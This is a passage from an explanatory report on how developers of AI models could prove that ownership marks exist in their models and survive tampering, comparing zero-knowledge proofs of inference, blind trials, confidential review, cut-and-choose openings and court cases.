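Until recently, the size of language models was a good reason not to build such proofs, because proving what a model does on a secret input requires proving billions of multiplications. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI while it runs, still judged in September 2026 that the cost was orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. Since then, cryptographers have proved replies from much larger models. The systems in the table were tested on different tasks and hardware, so their times show progress but aren't directly comparable.

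| | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ZKROWNN** (2023) | Image classifier, about 670,000 weights | 45 seconds | 128 bytes | 0.03 seconds | The key |
| **zkLLM** (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds | The weights |
| **Sable** (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 seconds | Nothing reliably |
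| **FlashProve** (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Just under four minutes for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 19 MB a request | 17 seconds | The weights |

The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the Sable figures come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). Solberg warns that Sable is not zero-knowledge and that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a private model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

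FlashProve is a provable inference prototype from Anthropic and outside cryptographers. A provider commits to a model and then proves that each reply came from it (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). Committing takes about 39 minutes per model, and proving costs 72 to 94 times as much as running the model normally (Pogorelec, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). That is too expensive to do for every customer's request, but a developer proving a mark needs to prove only a few dozen replies. By default, each FlashProve proof covers a single token, which would be enough for a one-word preset reply.

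FlashProve hides too little, which is a bigger obstacle than the computation it requires. It conceals the weights, but the person checking a reply sees the prompt and the answer, and for many marks these are the key. A developer that wants to prove a mark in its own private model has to hide both. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a prototype that also conceals a provider's hidden prompts, and reports a proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights in about 450 seconds. But the prototype checks random samples of the work, and by default it can accept a response in which the provider has substituted just under half of the tokens. It would need stricter settings before anyone relied on it to prove one short reply.

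Marks read directly from the weights might be easier to prove. A developer can read the watermark that Brown and colleagues designed just by adding up chosen weights, without running the model. The developer could commit to its weights and prove the sum while hiding which weights it chose. Nobody seems to have published such a proof for a large language model.

A zero-knowledge proof is the only method here that could convince a hostile state without requiring it to trust anyone's honesty, since the state can run the checking software itself. It still has to trust the mathematics and the code, and Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does not promise that FlashProve's paper, formal proofs and running program all match. The state also has to know the marking scheme, because if the developer hid that too, the checking software might be a program that always outputs yes. The proof is therefore most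 useful for schemes that already follow Kerckhoffs's principle. It establishes that the mark is in the model now, before any thief has touched it.

### A blind trial

A developer can let outsiders try to damage its mark, which tests more directly whether the mark survives. In a blind trial, an outside body would start with marked and unmarked versions of the same model. For each of 20 tests, it would toss a coin to choose a version, alter it as a thief might, and return it labelled only with a number. The developer would say which of the 20 came from the marked version, and the testers would publish the score but not the method.

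If the developer were guessing, it would have a one in two chance each time and a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of getting all 20 right. It would get 17 or more right about once in 776 trials. The coin makes guessing harder, because a developer who knew that exactly ten copies were marked could guess all of them correctly once in 184,756 attempts, more than five times as often as with the coin.

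A perfect score is much stronger evidence that a mark exists than that it nearly always survives. Only the marked copies test survival. If ten of the 20 copies were marked and the developer recognised all ten, a mark that survives 74 per cent of the time would still produce that result in about one trial in twenty. To show a survival rate above 95 per cent with the same confidence, the developer would have to recognise about 59 marked copies in a row.

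Published tests report high scores, but researchers usually run them on their own schemes. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) reports finding its mark in all 57 cases tested, with no false matches. Xu and Sheng correctly traced all 76 altered models in their test to one of six families. They did use models that other people had altered, choosing the most popular ones on Hugging Face, but those people were trying to improve or shrink the models, not to hide their origin. Heavy pruning reduced a model's similarity to its relatives to about 0.3, compared with 0.7 or more for most ordinary changes.

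A thief may reasonably doubt that the testers tried as hard as it would. Testers have a deadline, while a state may have a year, more computers and perhaps a stolen copy of the marking scheme. Testers whom the developer pays may also hold back in the hope of another contract. The developer could offer them a large bonus for every mark they destroyed, and they could publish how much computing power they used. The thief could then compare its resources with theirs, although nobody can measure how inventive they were.

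The trial also creates risks. The testers need the weights, so the developer has to either give more people access to them or run the trial on a smaller model, whose result may not carry over. The developer should reveal only the total score, because testers who learned which copies had escaped detection would have a list of successful attacks that one of them could pass on to thieves.

### Confidential review

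A developer could instead show everything, including its scheme, keys and failed tests, to a government institute or an auditor, and let the reviewer publish a short verdict. The BBC did something like this with the National Audit Office. A reviewer can also check things that a proof or a trial leaves out, such as whether the developer marks every copy, keeps the keys away from the weights and has practised tracing a leak.

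A reviewer's approval is stronger evidence that a mark is good if the reviewer would approve few bad marks. Suppose a thief thinks that 40 per cent of developers have good marks, and that the reviewer would approve 95 per cent of those. If the reviewer would also approve 80 per cent of the bad ones, approval raises the thief's estimate of the chance that a developer's mark is good from 40 to only 44 per cent. If the reviewer would approve just 20 per cent of the bad ones, the estimate rises to 76 per cent.

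A foreign state is likely to expect a reviewer to approve marks even if they are weak. A developer's own government wants to deter theft as much as the developer does, so its approval is little evidence that the marks work. It might even knowingly approve weak marks as a bluff. A private auditor with foreign clients has more to lose by lying, and a public record of failing some developers would make it more credible than any statement of independence. Inviting reviewers from the foreign state would solve the trust problem but reveal the scheme to that state.

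The rival may still learn the scheme by spying on the reviewer, much as the Soviet Union learned from spies that the United States could track Soviet submarines. A reviewer who checks several developers would be an especially attractive target.

### Revealing some marks and keeping others

A developer with many marks can lose a few and still have others. Russinovich and colleagues say that their method can be added to other fingerprints, and a developer could combine it with a watermark in the weights and an intrinsic fingerprint. It might publish one of these so that anyone could try to remove it, and keep the others secret. A thief who removed the published mark would still have to worry about the rest, but would have only the developer's word that they existed.

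A cryptographic technique called cut-and-choose could help, though applying it to marks is an inference. The developer inserts 20 separate sets of secret questions and publishes a hash of each. Outsiders pick ten sets at random, and the developer reveals them. If all ten work, most of the other ten probably work too. A developer that faked five of the 20 sets would escape detection only 1.6 per cent of the time, but one that faked a single set would escape half the time.

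The same draw could provide evidence that the marks survive changes to the model. Testers would alter the model before choosing which ten sets to try. If all ten still worked, most of the hidden sets would probably survive the same alteration. Outsiders would then have evidence about marks they never see, which neither a commitment alone nor a single published mark can provide.

The developer has to reveal ten sets of questions and describe the scheme publicly. The remaining sets may still work, since most of the unrevealed prompts in the partial leak described earlier still worked in the most resistant versions. But one weakness in the scheme could expose all 20 sets. A careful developer would hold back at least one mark of a very different kind, even though outsiders would learn nothing about it from the draw.

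### A publicised catch

The most convincing evidence that a mark works is a well-documented case in which a developer used it to catch a thief. Such a case shows that the mark existed, survived what a real thief did to the model, identified the right person and led to punishment. No other evidence here shows all four. Neither the miqu leak nor the Llama3-V affair is such a case.

Thieves will still consider who was caught, because catching a careless employee who posted an unaltered file is little evidence that an intelligence service would be caught too. They may also doubt that the mark identified the culprit, since a developer could learn the name from an informant and credit the mark to protect its source.

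Using a mark as evidence can let others remove it. Sheybani and colleagues see this as an obstacle to lawsuits, because a company that sues may have to show its proof to several parties, and anyone who learns the key can find and remove the watermark. Li and Wang had already argued in *Knowledge-Free Black-Box Watermark and Ownership Proof for Image Classification Neural Networks* (2022) that most schemes overlooked the damage done when evidence is exposed during an ownership check. Giving each copy its own key reduces the harm, because the owner then reveals only the key for the copy in dispute.

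An American judge can limit exposure of the secret by restricting evidence to the other side's lawyers and experts, sealing documents and closing part of a hearing. In criminal cases that involve classified information, the judge may let prosecutors give the defence a summary instead. Sheybani and colleagues suggest that expert witnesses could check a zero-knowledge proof without seeing the key.

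These protections have limits. An accused person has to be able to challenge the evidence, and an expert for the defence will want to know how often the check flags a model that was not stolen. In 2017 American prosecutors would not disclose the hacking tool that had identified a man accused of using a child-abuse website, so they dropped the charges. A judge also has no power over a foreign state that has obtained the sealed papers. Hiding more of the method also means that other thieves learn less from the case.

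A developer could use the mark to find the thief, then prove the case with other evidence, such as payment records, server logs or a confession, much as the BBC keeps its detection evidence out of court. This keeps the mark secret and still punishes the thief, but other thieves may conclude that ordinary detective work caught him.

A defendant can also object that the developer holds every key and could have leaked the copy. If the developer committed in advance to a list of which mark went to which customer, it could not reassign the marks after a leak. But one of the developer's employees might still have taken the customer's copy before delivery.

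### How the methods compare

The entries assume that the developer uses each method on its own, except that the zero-knowledge proof includes a key fixed in advance.

| Method | What it can establish | Who can be convinced | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Commitment, unopened** | Nothing yet, apart from the date | Nobody until the developer opens it | Nothing |
| **Commitment, opened** | The mark exists, and the owner did not choose the key afterwards | Anyone who can test the model | The key and the scheme |
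| **Zero-knowledge proof** | The mark exists in a particular model | Anyone able to check the proof, including a hostile state | The scheme |
| **Blind trial** | The mark exists and survives what the testers did | People who trust the testers' honesty and skill | The weights, to the testers |
| **Confidential review** | The mark exists, and perhaps survives the reviewer's tests | People who trust the reviewer | The scheme and possibly the keys, to the reviewer |
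| **Random opening of some marks** | Most of the hidden marks exist, and probably survive what the revealed ones survived | People who trust the draw and the tests | The scheme and the opened keys |
| **Publicised catch** | The mark survived one real thief, identified a copy and led to a penalty | People who trust the court or the published evidence | Often the key, sometimes the scheme |
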